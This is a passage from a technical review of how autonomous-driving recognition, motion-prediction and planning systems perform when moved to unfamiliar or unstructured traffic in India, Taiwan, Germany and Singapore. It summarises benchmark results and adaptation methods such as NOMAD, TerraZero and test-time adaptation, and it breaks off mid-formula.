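Researchers also disagree about which traffic is unstructured. *DriveIndia* (2025), which presents a set of 66,986 images, describes IDD as focused on "structured urban scenes", although IDD was meant to record unstructured ones. A result for "unstructured traffic" in one paper may therefore not apply to "unstructured traffic" in another.

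### Recognition away from home

*IDD* tested networks that assign every pixel a label, such as road, car or person. The score for each label is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap, divided by the area that either covers, and the overall score is the average across labels. A network trained on Cityscapes scored 76% on Cityscapes but 34% on the Indian images. The same type of network scored 70% on the Indian images after training on Indian images.

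Most of the European network's loss in India looks like the result of unfamiliarity rather than disorder, because the Indian network also did poorly in Europe. It scored 49% on Cityscapes, 27 points below the local network, compared with the European network's 36-point deficit in India. If disorder were the main problem, a network trained on Indian streets should have done well on European ones. The scores for separate labels also suggest unfamiliarity, since recognition of buildings, which does not depend on how people drive, fell from 75% to 32%.

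The Indian network had the smaller shortfall in the reverse test when the other dataset was American. It scored 16 points below the local network on American images, while the American network scored 38 points below the local one on Indian images. Training on more varied roads may well help a system work in other countries.

Most later work tests detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The usual score is mean average precision, or mAP. It first needs a rule for when a box is good enough:

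overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Suppose a car fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the right size but 20 pixels too far to the side. The two squares share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. The detection counts as correct if the minimum overlap is set at 0.50, but as a miss if it is set at 0.70.

The scorer then ranks the detections from most to least confident and goes down the list. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real vehicles found so far. Average precision is the average of precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, so both false alarms and missed vehicles reduce it. The final score averages this over the vehicle types and over ten overlap thresholds:

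mAP = (AP at 0.50 + AP at 0.55 + … + AP at 0.95) / 10

A detector that found every vehicle with no false alarms, but misplaced every box as badly as the one above, would pass at four of the ten thresholds and score 0.40. So a score of 0.40 doesn't necessarily mean the detector missed 60% of the vehicles.

Chandra and colleagues reported that detectors which did well on Waymo's data failed on METEOR, even after being trained on METEOR. One detector's score fell from 0.65 on Waymo's data to 0.08 on METEOR, but the score of the detector that did best on METEOR fell only from 0.37 to 0.33. Much of the failure therefore came from the particular detectors.

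They also split the test by conditions. One widely used detector, YOLOv3, scored 0.30 in medium traffic, by day, in the city and in normal weather. Heavy traffic reduced this to 0.21, but night and rain each reduced it to 0.13, and rural roads to 0.14. The detector did worse in light traffic than in medium traffic, and better with mixed road users than with uniform ones. The other three detectors showed the same pattern. Density and mixture, which people usually mean when they call Indian traffic chaotic, hurt recognition less than darkness did. Adverse conditions are scarcer in the training data, which could explain part of the difference.

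### Traffic cameras in Bengaluru

In November 2025, Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Science published a larger test in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*. They released UVH-26, a set of 26,646 images from about 2,800 police cameras in Bengaluru (Bangalore). About 565 students checked and corrected boxes that a detector had already drawn. The best detector scored 0.40 for cars, buses and lorries when trained only on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, and 0.67 after training on UVH-26. At the lenient overlap threshold of 0.50, the scores were 0.54 and 0.88, so badly placed boxes don't fully explain the gap.

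Nearly all the improvement came from buses and lorries. Scores rose from 0.25 to 0.62 for buses and from 0.31 to 0.67 for lorries, but only from 0.65 to 0.73 for cars. The test counted Indian minibuses as buses, so a detector that had not learned this would score lower however the traffic behaved. The cameras were also fixed high above the street, where vehicles look smaller and hide one another more than in ordinary photographs. Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the gap to this change of viewpoint. Their test had only 400 images, and its baseline was a general-purpose detector that had not been adapted for driving.

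The follow-up partly separates these causes. *BMD-45* (Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues, 2026) uses about 46,000 images from 3,679 Bengaluru cameras and compares detectors trained on different collections. A detector trained on images from fixed cameras above Chinese highways scored 0.34 on cars, buses and vans, while the same model trained in Bengaluru scored 0.84. Since both collections come from fixed cameras, a change from street level to pole height can't explain this gap. However, the Chinese collection has 1.2 million bounding boxes but only about 8,250 different vehicles, and the local detector had the advantage of training on images from the same camera network as the test.

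On another set of Bengaluru images, the best detector trained on IDD, whose images also come from India but were taken from a different camera height, scored 0.46. The best detectors trained on images from Indian traffic cameras, which match the test images in both country and height, scored only 0.39. That collection is small, with about 4,400 images from a narrow range of views. Variety in the training data seems to matter at least as much as its country of origin.

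A recognition error does not necessarily lead to a crash. These tests score single images, whereas a car receives many images a second and may also have radar and lidar, so it can often detect an object moments after missing it. However, if it has never learned to recognise a type of vehicle, it may miss it every time. The tests also give a distant parked lorry the same weight as one directly ahead.

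In the Hyderabad lidar tests by Dokania and colleagues, detectors trained on local data scored about 0.88 for vehicles within 10 metres but no more than 0.30 for those beyond 25 metres. By the stopping distances worked out earlier, a car doing 15 km/h can stop within 10 metres, so the high score is the relevant one. At 50 km/h it needs more than 25 metres to stop, and the low score becomes a safety problem.

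### Predicting what riders and traffic will do

Recognition tests mostly measure covariate shift, in which objects such as lorries look different from city to city but their correct labels stay the same. Looser rule-following should matter more for predicting what road users will do. Some recent tests use vision-language models for this prediction. These models learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a scene in words.

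*RoadscapesQA* is a limited example. Iyer and colleagues tested four such models on Indian road scenes, with 500 questions in each of three categories. Accuracy on counting questions ranged from 19% to 67%, and some of those questions needed only a yes or no. When the models had to describe an object, such as by giving a lorry's colour, the test flagged 51% to 62% of answers as hallucinations, meaning that their wording differed too much from the reference answer. All four models are old by 2026 standards (one is GPT-4o, from 2024). The study made no comparison with orderly roads, so the errors may have little to do with India.

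*MotoVerse*, from IIIT Hyderabad, is more informative because it labels the conditions in each clip. Sixteen riders recorded more than 50 hours of traffic over about 700 km with a single forward-facing camera. Paturkar and colleagues cut the footage into 949 clips averaging 17 seconds, each containing one rider manoeuvre, and marked the paths of over 31,000 surrounding vehicles, more than half of them two-wheelers. They labelled 693 clips for strong camera motion caused by leaning, steering and vibration, 457 for weak traffic structure, and 210 for blocked views. A clip could have several labels. Weak structure means that road users kept straying from the lanes, not that signs or markings were missing.

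In one task, a model had to identify which of seven manoeuvres a rider was making from the first part of a clip. Always answering "left turn" would be right 30.7% of the time. Given half the manoeuvre, conventional video networks trained on MotoVerse were right 45% to 53% of the time. General-purpose vision-language models tested zero-shot (without training on the clips) were right 30% to 34% of the time, about the same as the constant guess. Zero-shot models built for driving ranged from 10% to 41%. The best of these reached 60% when given the whole manoeuvre, but that no longer tests anticipation. Five people with no connection to the project averaged 79% on a sample of half-finished manoeuvres, so the clips contained enough information to do better than the models did.

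The other task was to watch a vehicle for half a second and predict its position in the image over the next 1.5 seconds. The error is the distance between the predicted and true positions, divided by the vehicle's apparent size. The simplest baseline assumes the vehicle stays where it was last seen.

| Method | All clips | Weak traffic structure | Strong rider motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position held | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.763 |
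| SGNet, trained on MotoVerse | 0.389 | 0.372 | 0.402 |
| BiTraP, trained on MotoVerse | 0.423 | 0.401 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, zero-shot | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.547 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, zero-shot | 0.703 | 0.697 | 0.757 |

The rider's own motion raised every model's error, while weak structure lowered it. The baseline's error, in the first row, is how far vehicles moved in the image. They moved less in the weakly structured clips, perhaps because such traffic is often slow. SGNet's error was 55% of the baseline's both over all clips and in the weakly structured ones, so weak structure made practically no difference relative to the amount of movement. The lower error therefore doesn't mean that lane-straying makes people easier to predict.

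The two conditions were about equally harmful for the manoeuvre task. The trained video networks lost up to about five percentage points under either, or around seven of the weakly structured test clips.

These results are evidence against the idea that loose lane discipline by itself makes traffic unpredictable, but only over 1.5 seconds, when momentum largely determines where a vehicle goes. Over the next several seconds, whether it will yield at a junction matters more, and *MotoVerse* did not test forecasts that long. The effect of rider motion may also be much smaller for a car, which does not lean into turns.

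Paturkar and colleagues tuned 0.3% of the parameters of two vision-language models on 566 local clips. One model's accuracy halfway through a manoeuvre rose from 30.0% to 67.8%, and that of the other, which had already learned from driving data, rose from 33.7% to 76.3%. Since a few hundred local clips raised accuracy this much, the poor zero-shot scores reflect a lack of local data and do not prove a lasting obstacle. Tuning also improved the models' predictions of other vehicles' paths, but both remained behind SGNet. They had trained on about 2,500 path samples, against nearly 22,000 for SGNet, so a shortage of examples may partly explain the remaining gap too.

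## Experiments that test trained systems in unfamiliar traffic

In the Indian motorcycle tests, models forecast 1.5 seconds ahead and no car had to act on the forecasts. Several experiments published in 2026 go further by testing both motion predictors and planners on traffic from Taiwan and Germany. These systems were developed mostly on recordings from the United States and Singapore, and in most cases researchers did not retrain them.

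### Forecasting scooters in Taiwan

The *HetroD* recordings come from drones hovering 100 to 120 metres above six busy sites in Taiwan. Three are junctions with traffic lights, two are junctions without, and one is a straight road. Vulnerable road users made up 70% of the traffic in the 17.5 hours of recordings, and scooters outnumbered cars. Riders weave between lanes, cut queues and negotiate right of way informally.

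The prediction test uses an error measure called Brier-FDE. Predictors usually output several possible paths for a road user and give each one a probability. In the definition given by *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025),

Brier-FDE = *d* + (1 − *p*)²

where *d* is the distance in metres between the road user's true final position and the nearest predicted endpoint, and *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to that path. If the nearest endpoint is 2 metres off and the predictor gave it a 30% chance, the error is 2 + 0.49 = 2.49. The penalty for low confidence can never exceed 1, so a large error is nearly all distance.

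The table shows the average error of MTR, a widely used predictor, after training on each of four datasets. Researchers recorded nuScenes (in the United States and Singapore) and Waymo's dataset from moving cars, and used drones to record the Taiwanese and Tianjin datasets. The Tianjin dataset is the one from a Chinese junction with traffic lights.

| MTR trained on | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Waymo | Tested on Tianjin | Tested on Taiwan |
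|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.95 | 10.43 | 5.14 | 6.76 |
| Waymo | 4.01 | 2.28 | 4.26 | 6.71 |
| Tianjin | 16.07 | 26.34 | 2.06 | 3.30 |
| Taiwan | 21.39 | 26.49 | 3.71 | 0.44 |

The Waymo-trained model's error nearly tripled in Taiwan, from 2.28 to 6.71. Even the best of its predictions ended more than 5.7 metres from the correct position on average, enough to put a scooter in the wrong lane or on the wrong side of the car.

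The rest of the table suggests that this was due more to unfamiliarity than to disorder in Taiwanese traffic. The nuScenes-trained model did worse on Waymo's data, which was recorded in American cities, than on Taiwan's. The model trained in Taiwan did very badly on Waymo's data, with an error of 26.49. The networks trained on Indian and European images showed the same pattern of failure in both directions.

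Viewpoint probably explains much of this. A drone sees every road user without interruption, but a car's sensors lose sight of people behind other vehicles, so the recorded paths are incomplete. MTR also searches for paths around a set of typical endpoints taken from its training data. *HetroD* reports that a large gap remained even when MTR was given the endpoints of the test data, and concludes that viewpoint is the more likely cause. The Tianjin-trained model had half the Waymo-trained model's error in Taiwan, but the Tianjin data resembles the Taiwan data in both its drone view and its many riders, so this result can't separate their effects.

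Results from a second predictor, Wayformer, suggest that disorder plays a somewhat larger role. After it was trained on Waymo's data, its error was 2.67 on nuScenes but 10.75 in Taiwan. After it was trained on nuScenes, its error was similarly high on Waymo's data (8.79) and in Taiwan (9.37).

When MTR was trained on local data, its error in Taiwan fell to 0.44, well below the 2.28 that the Waymo-trained model achieved on its own data. Taiwanese traffic isn't necessarily easier to predict, because errors in metres are naturally smaller where people travel shorter distances. The researchers had also split the scenes at random between training and testing, so the model's training data covered all six sites and it could learn the usual paths through each. When they tested it at sites missing from its training data, the error rose to 1.17. When they trained it on the morning rush hour and tested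 it on the quieter late morning, the error was 0.42, close to the original 0.44. A new junction therefore affected the error far more than a change in the amount of traffic, though a model trained in quiet traffic might have had more trouble with the rush hour.

Two-wheelers were the hardest to predict. The Waymo-trained model had an error of 8.69 for them, against 3.64 for vehicles and 2.85 for pedestrians, who don't get far in a few seconds. With local training, the errors fell to 1.16 for two-wheelers and 0.83 for vehicles, which narrowed the gap between them from a factor of 2.4 to 1.4. Dense scenes with many kinds of road user raised the Waymo-trained model's error by 60% compared with simpler scenes, but the local model's by only 18%. Mixed traffic seems to be harder to predict, but much more so for a model trained on little of it.

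### Planners among the scooters

*HetroD* also tested two planners in 4,420 simulated scenes, in which the planner replaced one recorded car. The simpler planner, IDM (Intelligent Driver Model), follows the centre line of its lane and sets its speed by the gap to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed considers several paths slightly to the left or right of the centre line at different speeds, and picks the one that does best on safety, progress and comfort.

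| Planner | Measure | nuPlan cities | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| IDM | At-fault collisions per scene | 0.016 | 0.074 |
| PDM-Closed | Overall score (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| PDM-Closed | At-fault collisions per scene | 0.006 | 0.040 |

The comparison scenes come from nuPlan, a driving dataset and simulator covering Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. PDM-Closed had at-fault collisions almost seven times as often in Taiwan as in the nuPlan scenes, and IDM had them nearly five times as often. Side contact with vulnerable road users made up 55% of PDM-Closed's collisions and 42% of IDM's, and was several times as common as hitting them head-on.

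Neither planner learned to drive from recordings, so misleading training data can't explain their weakness, which lies in their design. Both start from a lane, and IDM responds only to what is in front of it, whereas a scooter in Taiwan may be passing on either side. The researchers also turned off the usual penalty for leaving the road, because the planners followed the mapped centre lines so rigidly on narrow streets that off-road errors would have obscured all other differences in the scores. The overall scores in the table are therefore more favourable to the planners than they would have been with the penalty.

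All six sites have detailed maps and half have working signals, so the experiment mainly tests how the planners handle heterogeneous traffic. It doesn't measure how much worse they would do if the lane lines were missing as well.

### Road users who cannot react

A more serious problem with the collision rates is that the other road users in these scenes were recordings. Suppose a scooter was following closely to one side of a car driving at 20 km/h in the original video. If the planner slows the car to 10 km/h, the recorded scooter continues as before and may run into it, although a real rider would have braked or swerved. The scoring counts only collisions classified as the car's fault, which should exclude some of these false crashes, but fault is hard to assign in side contacts.

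*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. In 2,636 nuPlan scenes, the researchers had the car turn, change lanes or change speed differently from the recording. With replayed traffic, an average of 0.98 surrounding vehicles per scene hit the car and were at fault. With the best learned traffic models, which could respond to the car, the average was about 0.14, or about one-seventh as many. The researchers chose scenes in which the altered path would cause a conflict, so this reduction is much too large to apply to the Taiwanese results. Still, some of the planners' extra collisions in those results are probably artefacts of the replay, since riders who pass closely rely on everyone being able to adjust.

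Traffic models that learn from recordings also have flaws. One of the best models in the same tests caused 0.01 collisions per scene when it controlled every vehicle, including the car under test, but 0.14 when an outside system drove that car. Because the model learned from recordings, it too is less reliable in situations they don't cover.

The nuPlan simulator has a reactive mode, but it is of limited use for disorderly streets. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning* that simulated cars in this mode follow lane centre lines and adjust their speed by the IDM formula. Pedestrians and cyclists are still replayed recordings, because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". This leaves out the mutual adjustment that got Trautman's robot through the dining hall. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the formula-driven cars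 with learned ones that behave more realistically, which should help at least with the cars.

Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. A pedestrian who stopped for the original driver will stop again, whatever the software does. Recorded pedestrians also can't learn that the car always yields and start walking in front of it, as Millard-Ball's pedestrians would.

### Orderly cities that the planners had not seen

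A fair test of how planners handle disorderly traffic needs a comparison with traffic that is only unfamiliar. A benchmark published by Canevaro and colleagues in July 2026 comes close to providing that comparison. They converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into 1,182 nuPlan scenes, then tested five planners that had been developed on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data. Each planner drove for 15 seconds in each scene.

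The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines two kinds of measure. Karnchanachari and colleagues give its form as

scene score = (product of pass-or-fail measures) × (weighted average of the rest)

The pass-or-fail measures include at-fault collisions, staying on the road and making progress, though some allow half marks. The weighted average covers comfort, speed limits, distance travelled and time to collision. A planner that covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance gets zero for the scene, the same as one that crashes badly. A low score may therefore mean that the planner drove dangerously, or only that it made too little progress.

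With replayed traffic, the scores were as follows.

| Driver | Home cities | All new sites | Munich | Sindelfingen | Stuttgart | Berlin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded humans | 96 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 97 | 85 | 94 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 73 | 58 | 74 | 73 | 73 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 48 | 57 | 27 | 60 | 55 | 78 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 37 | 22 | 49 | 32 | 27 | 37 |
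| PLUTO (imitation plus rules) | 93 | 37 | 46 | 12 | 55 | 62 | 60 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84 | 34 | 29 | 29 | 41 | 44 | 40 |

In their home cities, four of the five planners scored within four points of one another. At the new sites, scores fell by around 60% for the three planners trained by imitation, 48% for PDM-Closed and 23% for CaRL. Canevaro and colleagues give the largest fall as 76%, for the Diffusion Planner in Munich, but PLUTO's score fell by 87% in Sindelfingen, from 93 to 12.

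The planners' scores fell even though the scoring was lenient. Canevaro and colleagues had relaxed several thresholds because the original ones penalised the recorded human drivers. A car could now stray 3 metres off the drivable area instead of 30 centimetres, and could come within half a second of a collision instead of a full second. The original thresholds would have lowered the planners' scores further, along with the human drivers' scores.

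The planners failed in different ways. The Diffusion Planner had at-fault collisions in 21% of scenes. PDM-Closed and CaRL both had them in 11%, the lowest rate of the five planners. But PDM-Closed travelled only half as far as the human drivers on average, and it hardly moved in a third of the scenes. This is the freezing robot problem again, in a planner that a large company might well consider safe. CaRL travelled 83% of the human distance, so it had fewer collisions than PDM-Closed for the distance covered. When the simulated cars could react, PDM-Closed had the lowest collision rate, at 10% against CaRL's 16%, but the two were about equal for the distance covered.

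CaRL's advantage may come partly from the benchmark. The planner learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort, and the benchmark measures much the same things. CaRL also trained in both replayed and reactive traffic, whereas an imitation planner has trouble even with the change from one to the other. *CaRL* (2025), which introduced the planner, reports that the Diffusion Planner's score in its home cities fell from 90 to 83 when the surrounding cars began to react. Canevaro and colleagues say they can't yet separate the effects of the reward, the training and the network design.

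### How much of the loss comes from disorder

Unfamiliarity may not explain all these losses, because the German sites are less orderly than the reputation of German city traffic suggests. Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues (2025), who published the original recordings, describe the Munich site in *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data* as a street where cars move cautiously through a heavy crowd, with cyclists in every direction. The Sindelfingen site is a car park that supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenes, so it heavily affects any average over all of them. *DeepUrban* (Selzer and Flohr, 2026) mentions jaywalking in Munich and irregular driving in the Sindelfingen car park, at what appear to be the same sites. Both sites are partly unstructured by the definition used here.

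Berlin and Stuttgart are better tests of unfamiliarity. The Berlin recordings show a main road with a 50 km/h limit, and the Stuttgart recordings show a T-junction without traffic lights, where Selzer and Flohr found traffic "more fluent and suburban-like". The planners still did badly in both cities. In Berlin, CaRL lost 22% of its home score, PLUTO 33%, PDM-Closed 41%, PlanTF 48% and the Diffusion Planner 70%. Losses in Stuttgart were similar, ranging from 23% to 65%.

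The tests also included a junction in San Francisco, an American city missing from the training data. The pure imitation planners, PlanTF and the Diffusion Planner, lost more than half their scores there, about as much as at the German junction in Stuttgart. CaRL and PDM-Closed lost only 8% and 16%.

Older studies had similar results. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a planner only on data from Las Vegas, and its score in reactive traffic fell from 0.57 to 0.32 in Pittsburgh, where drivers have a local custom about who goes first in a left turn. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites another study in which errors and collisions rose substantially when planners were moved to a new city without retraining.

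Unfamiliarity with German driving explains only part of the drop in Berlin. The recorded human drivers also scored 11 points lower there than in nuPlan's cities, which suggests that the scoring or the conversion from drone footage lowered all the scores there. Pedestrians and cyclists suddenly appearing in larger numbers may also have contributed, though less than in Munich.

PDM-Closed was tested in both experiments, so its results allow a rough comparison between Taiwan and Germany. Its score fell by 16% in Taiwanese scooter traffic and by 41% on the Berlin main road. It had at-fault collisions in about 4% of scenes in Taiwan and 11% at the German and San Francisco sites. These results can't be used to rank the places, because the two tests chose and scored scenes too differently, and the Taiwanese test had no off-road penalty. But they do show that a planner can perform as badly in unfamiliar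 orderly traffic as in traffic that people would call chaotic. A developer whose system fails in Bangalore should therefore also test it in a place like Berlin before attributing the failure to how people drive in Bangalore.

The same benchmark also tested for the compounding errors of imitation learning by disturbing the car's steering and acceleration, somewhat as a crosswind would. In the home cities, the strongest lasting disturbance reduced CaRL's score from 94 to 87, PDM-Closed's from 93 to 70 and PlanTF's from 84 to 43. At the new sites, every planner's score fell by less, between 4 and 11 points. Canevaro and colleagues take the combined results to mean that noise makes generalising harder. A simpler reading is that many scenes at the new sites already scored zero, so noise could not lower their scores further.

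### Changing one thing at a time

Moving a planner to Munich or Taiwan changes the streets, the road users and their habits all at once. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids this by using 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial graphics. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one way, such as an animal crossing the road where the training scenes had a pedestrian. The pairs cover 17 types of change.

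All seven trained systems did worse on the altered routes, and their success rates fell by 22.8% on average. To check that the routes could be completed, the researchers wrote a rule-based driver with perfect information about its surroundings, and its success rate fell by less than 2%.

Results varied widely around this average, depending on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues rated the four strongest systems with a score that combined success rate and driving quality. Objects that should have made no difference, such as roadworks in a neighbouring lane, did little harm. New-looking things that a car should slow down for reduced the score by 7%, and new obstacles that it had to steer around reduced it by 34%. Situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour reduced it by 54%.

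Some of those situations would be normal on the Bangalore side street. In one, a small group of pedestrians walks along the car's lane, and the car should follow slowly or overtake with care. SimLingo, a system built on a vision-language model, scored 98.5 on the ordinary version of this route and 19.7 on the altered one, where it collided in 87% of runs. The text it generated to describe its driving often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist, so it had apparently learned to follow vehicles but not pedestrians.

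Another test comes close to isolating weak rule adherence. The training scenes include emergency vehicles that take the right of way from the self-driving car. When the researchers replaced the emergency vehicle with an ordinary car that moved in the same way, SimLingo and another system, PlanT 2.0, had noticeably more collisions. A system that tracked the other vehicle's speed and direction would have had enough information to avoid it, but both systems seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles break the rules of priority. The theory predicts this kind of mistake when a system is moved to a city where any car may take the right of way.

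Other pairs test reliance on signs and markings. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it can't fail to see anything. It scored 100 at a roadworks site with a warning sign and cones, and 0 when the researchers removed the cones but left the sign in its way. TransFuser++, which uses cameras and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign. Both had learned to change lanes in response to particular objects that usually accompany roadworks, rather than the more general rule that a car can't drive through things. A system like that would be likely to fail where people mark an obstruction with a branch or a pile of stones, or don't mark it at all.

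With 100 pairs and 17 types of change, each type has only about six pairs, so the results for single situations are rough. The seven systems also learned to drive mostly or entirely in CARLA, which has so few objects and scenes that systems can do well by learning shortcuts. A commercial system trained on millions of kilometres of real roads has been exposed to many more kinds of obstacle. The experiment is strong evidence of how trained systems fail, but its figures are weak evidence of how often a robotaxi would fail, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't argue that they apply to real roads.

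### Roads without markings in a mine

*UnsDrive*, the August 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues, uses "unstructured scenes" in its title to mean unmarked mine roads. Its experiment therefore bears on missing infrastructure, not on loose rule-following.

The system replaces lanes with a three-dimensional map of the space around the truck, in which each small block is occupied, free or unknown. A block that the lidar has observed in 6 of the last 10 frames gets a 40% probability of being unknown. The planner then generates several possible paths and gives each point on them a risk,

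risk = *P*(occupied) + α · *P*(unknown)

where α is between 0 and 1. Driving into space that nobody has seen therefore counts against a path, though less than driving into a wall. An ordinary planner might treat the unseen space behind a heap of earth as free.

Zeng and colleagues compared their system with four city-driving methods that they had adapted to the mine. In closed-loop tests in a simulated mine, their system completed 69% of its routes and the best adapted method completed 58%. Without the map of unknown space and the two features that depend on it, their system completed 55%, so most of its advantage seems to come from those components.

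The other methods had adapted to the mine first, so the experiments don't show how a city system would perform without doing so. They also include no city roads, so they can't separate the effect of missing markings from the effects of dust, slopes and the handling of a heavy truck. Even so, the system designed for the mine failed on nearly a third of its routes, although its own developers built the simulator and the other vehicles followed the rules.

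## Experiments in adapting systems to new places

Most of the planners that did badly in Germany and Taiwan were tested there unchanged. A developer opening a service in a new city would map the streets first and probably also record local driving, which is slow and expensive. Several recent experiments measure how much of the lost performance a system can regain and how little local data it needs to do so. Most move systems between Boston and Singapore, because two large public datasets, nuScenes and nuPlan, cover both cities. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore.

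### Practising on the new city's map

In one test scene from *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, four simulated cars approach a curve in Boston. All four use the same driving policy (the program that chooses a car's movements), which was trained on recordings made in Singapore. One car keeps left, as drivers do in Singapore, drifts into the oncoming lane and hits another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the scene, three of the four cars have collided, two have left the road, and none has reached its destination.

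The paper's remedy is a method called NOMAD, which retrains the policy without any recordings of how people drive in the new city. The policy first learns by imitation from 3,200 nine-second scenes in its home city. A program then takes a lane-level map of the new city and scatters cars along the lanes, each with a destination further down the road. Besides the map, it needs only speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. Copies of the policy drive all the cars. Each copy gains 1 point for reaching its destination, and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road. The policy gradually changes to earn more points, but pays a penalty for abandoning the habits it learned from people. In simplified form, training maximises

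average reward − 0.08 × *D*(old policy, new policy)

where *D* grows when the new policy gives a low probability to movements that the old one considered likely. Policies that practised from scratch, with no human habits to preserve, reached their destinations 99% of the time but drove less like people. A billion steps of practice take 72 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so computing is a minor cost.

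| Share of runs | Boston policy in Singapore, before | After | Singapore policy in Boston, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination | 42.3% | 92.3% | 36.7% | 86.4% |
| Failed after a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| Failed after leaving the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |

(Some cars both collided and left the road, so the failures add up to slightly more than the total.)

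This improvement is larger than the gap between policies trained on recordings from the two cities. A policy that imitated 3,200 scenes from Singapore reached its destination there only 55% of the time, 13 points more than the Boston policy. Most of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore therefore came from imitating too few examples, a weakness that practice also corrected. But when the policy practised on the Boston map instead, its success rate in Singapore levelled off much lower. Adding the 3,200 Singapore recordings to practice on the Singapore map brought only a modest further gain.

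The policy mainly learned the shape of the roads from NOMAD. Most of the failures NOMAD eliminated in Singapore involved leaving the road, and collisions were fairly rare from the start. The policy also had little practice with other drivers. In the median practice scene, cars were 124 metres from their nearest neighbour on average, compared with 27 metres in recorded Singapore traffic. Even the recorded test scenes had a median of only three vehicles.

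During practice, the policy met few other drivers, and those were copies of itself. When the researchers replaced the copies with recorded traffic in a further test, the success rate fell somewhat but stayed well above the rate before retraining. They suggest that the policy had learned to rely on other drivers making room in return, which recorded drivers can't do. They also say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map. Practice on a map of Bangalore would teach the policy the city's streets, but the traffic around it would still drive much as people do in Boston.

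### Whether systems memorise their home traffic

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that some trained systems do more than memorise the traffic they were trained on, despite what the head-on collision in Boston appears to show. Its policies, developed at the software company Applied Intuition, learn entirely by self-play, without copying human drivers.

The TerraZero simulator takes a real map and fills it with randomly placed cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. It adds roadworks, crashed vehicles and pedestrians who cross outside crossings, and varies the vehicles' size and handling between episodes. The policy receives rewards for reaching goals and penalties for collisions, leaving the road, uncomfortable driving and travelling against the lane direction. It also receives the current reward weights, so it learns a range of driving styles.

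Wu and colleagues trained five policies on different sets of maps and tested each in five places. They scored realism from 0 to 1 by comparing the simulated cars' speeds, turns and distances from other objects with those of recorded drivers in the same place. In Singapore, a policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747, one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748, and one trained on Waymo's maps, which have only right-hand traffic, scored 0.753. Each score came from about 100 scenes, so these differences are too small to show that any of the three policies was more realistic than the others.

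On an American map, "keep to the right" and "follow the direction of your lane" lead to the same behaviour, so a policy could earn its rewards by learning either rule. Testing it somewhere with left-hand traffic, such as Singapore, shows which one it has learned. A policy that had memorised the right-hand side would have done very badly there, as the Singapore policy did in Boston, so the TerraZero policies had evidently learned to follow the lane. Whether a system memorises its home traffic therefore seems to depend on how it learns. The German tests also suggest this, since CaRL, which also learned from rewards, lost much less of its score there than the planners that learned by imitation.

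None of the realism score's components directly measures which side of the road a car is on, so a second score from the same experiment is more convincing. It takes the worst of four safety measures, including driving in the correct direction, so a car on the wrong side would score badly however smoothly it drove. The five policies averaged 0.833 on this second score in Singapore, among the highest results for any test location, although four of them had never trained on left-hand traffic.

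This success depends on the simulator's map, which gives each lane a direction, so the policy doesn't have to work out from cameras or other vehicles which way traffic flows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be used where detailed lane maps are missing. It would also be less useful where the lanes are mapped but people disregard them. On the one-way streets in Bangalore where people ride the wrong way, a driver can't infer from a lane's direction where traffic will come from.

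### Adjusting during the drive

NOMAD and TerraZero both give the policy exact positions from a simulator. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested systems that have to work from camera images. They trained one of these, the end-to-end system SparseDrive, only on recordings from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore.

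Path error in their results is the distance between the positions the system planned for the next three seconds and those the human driver reached. The collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit another road user.

| Place | Path error before | After | Collision rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
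| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The "after" columns show the effect of test-time adaptation, in which the system adjusts itself while it is in use, with no local recordings beforehand and nobody labelling anything. Two signals guide the adjustment. One is the system's uncertainty about the objects it detects. If it gives a detection a probability *q* of being correct, the uncertainty is

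−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*)

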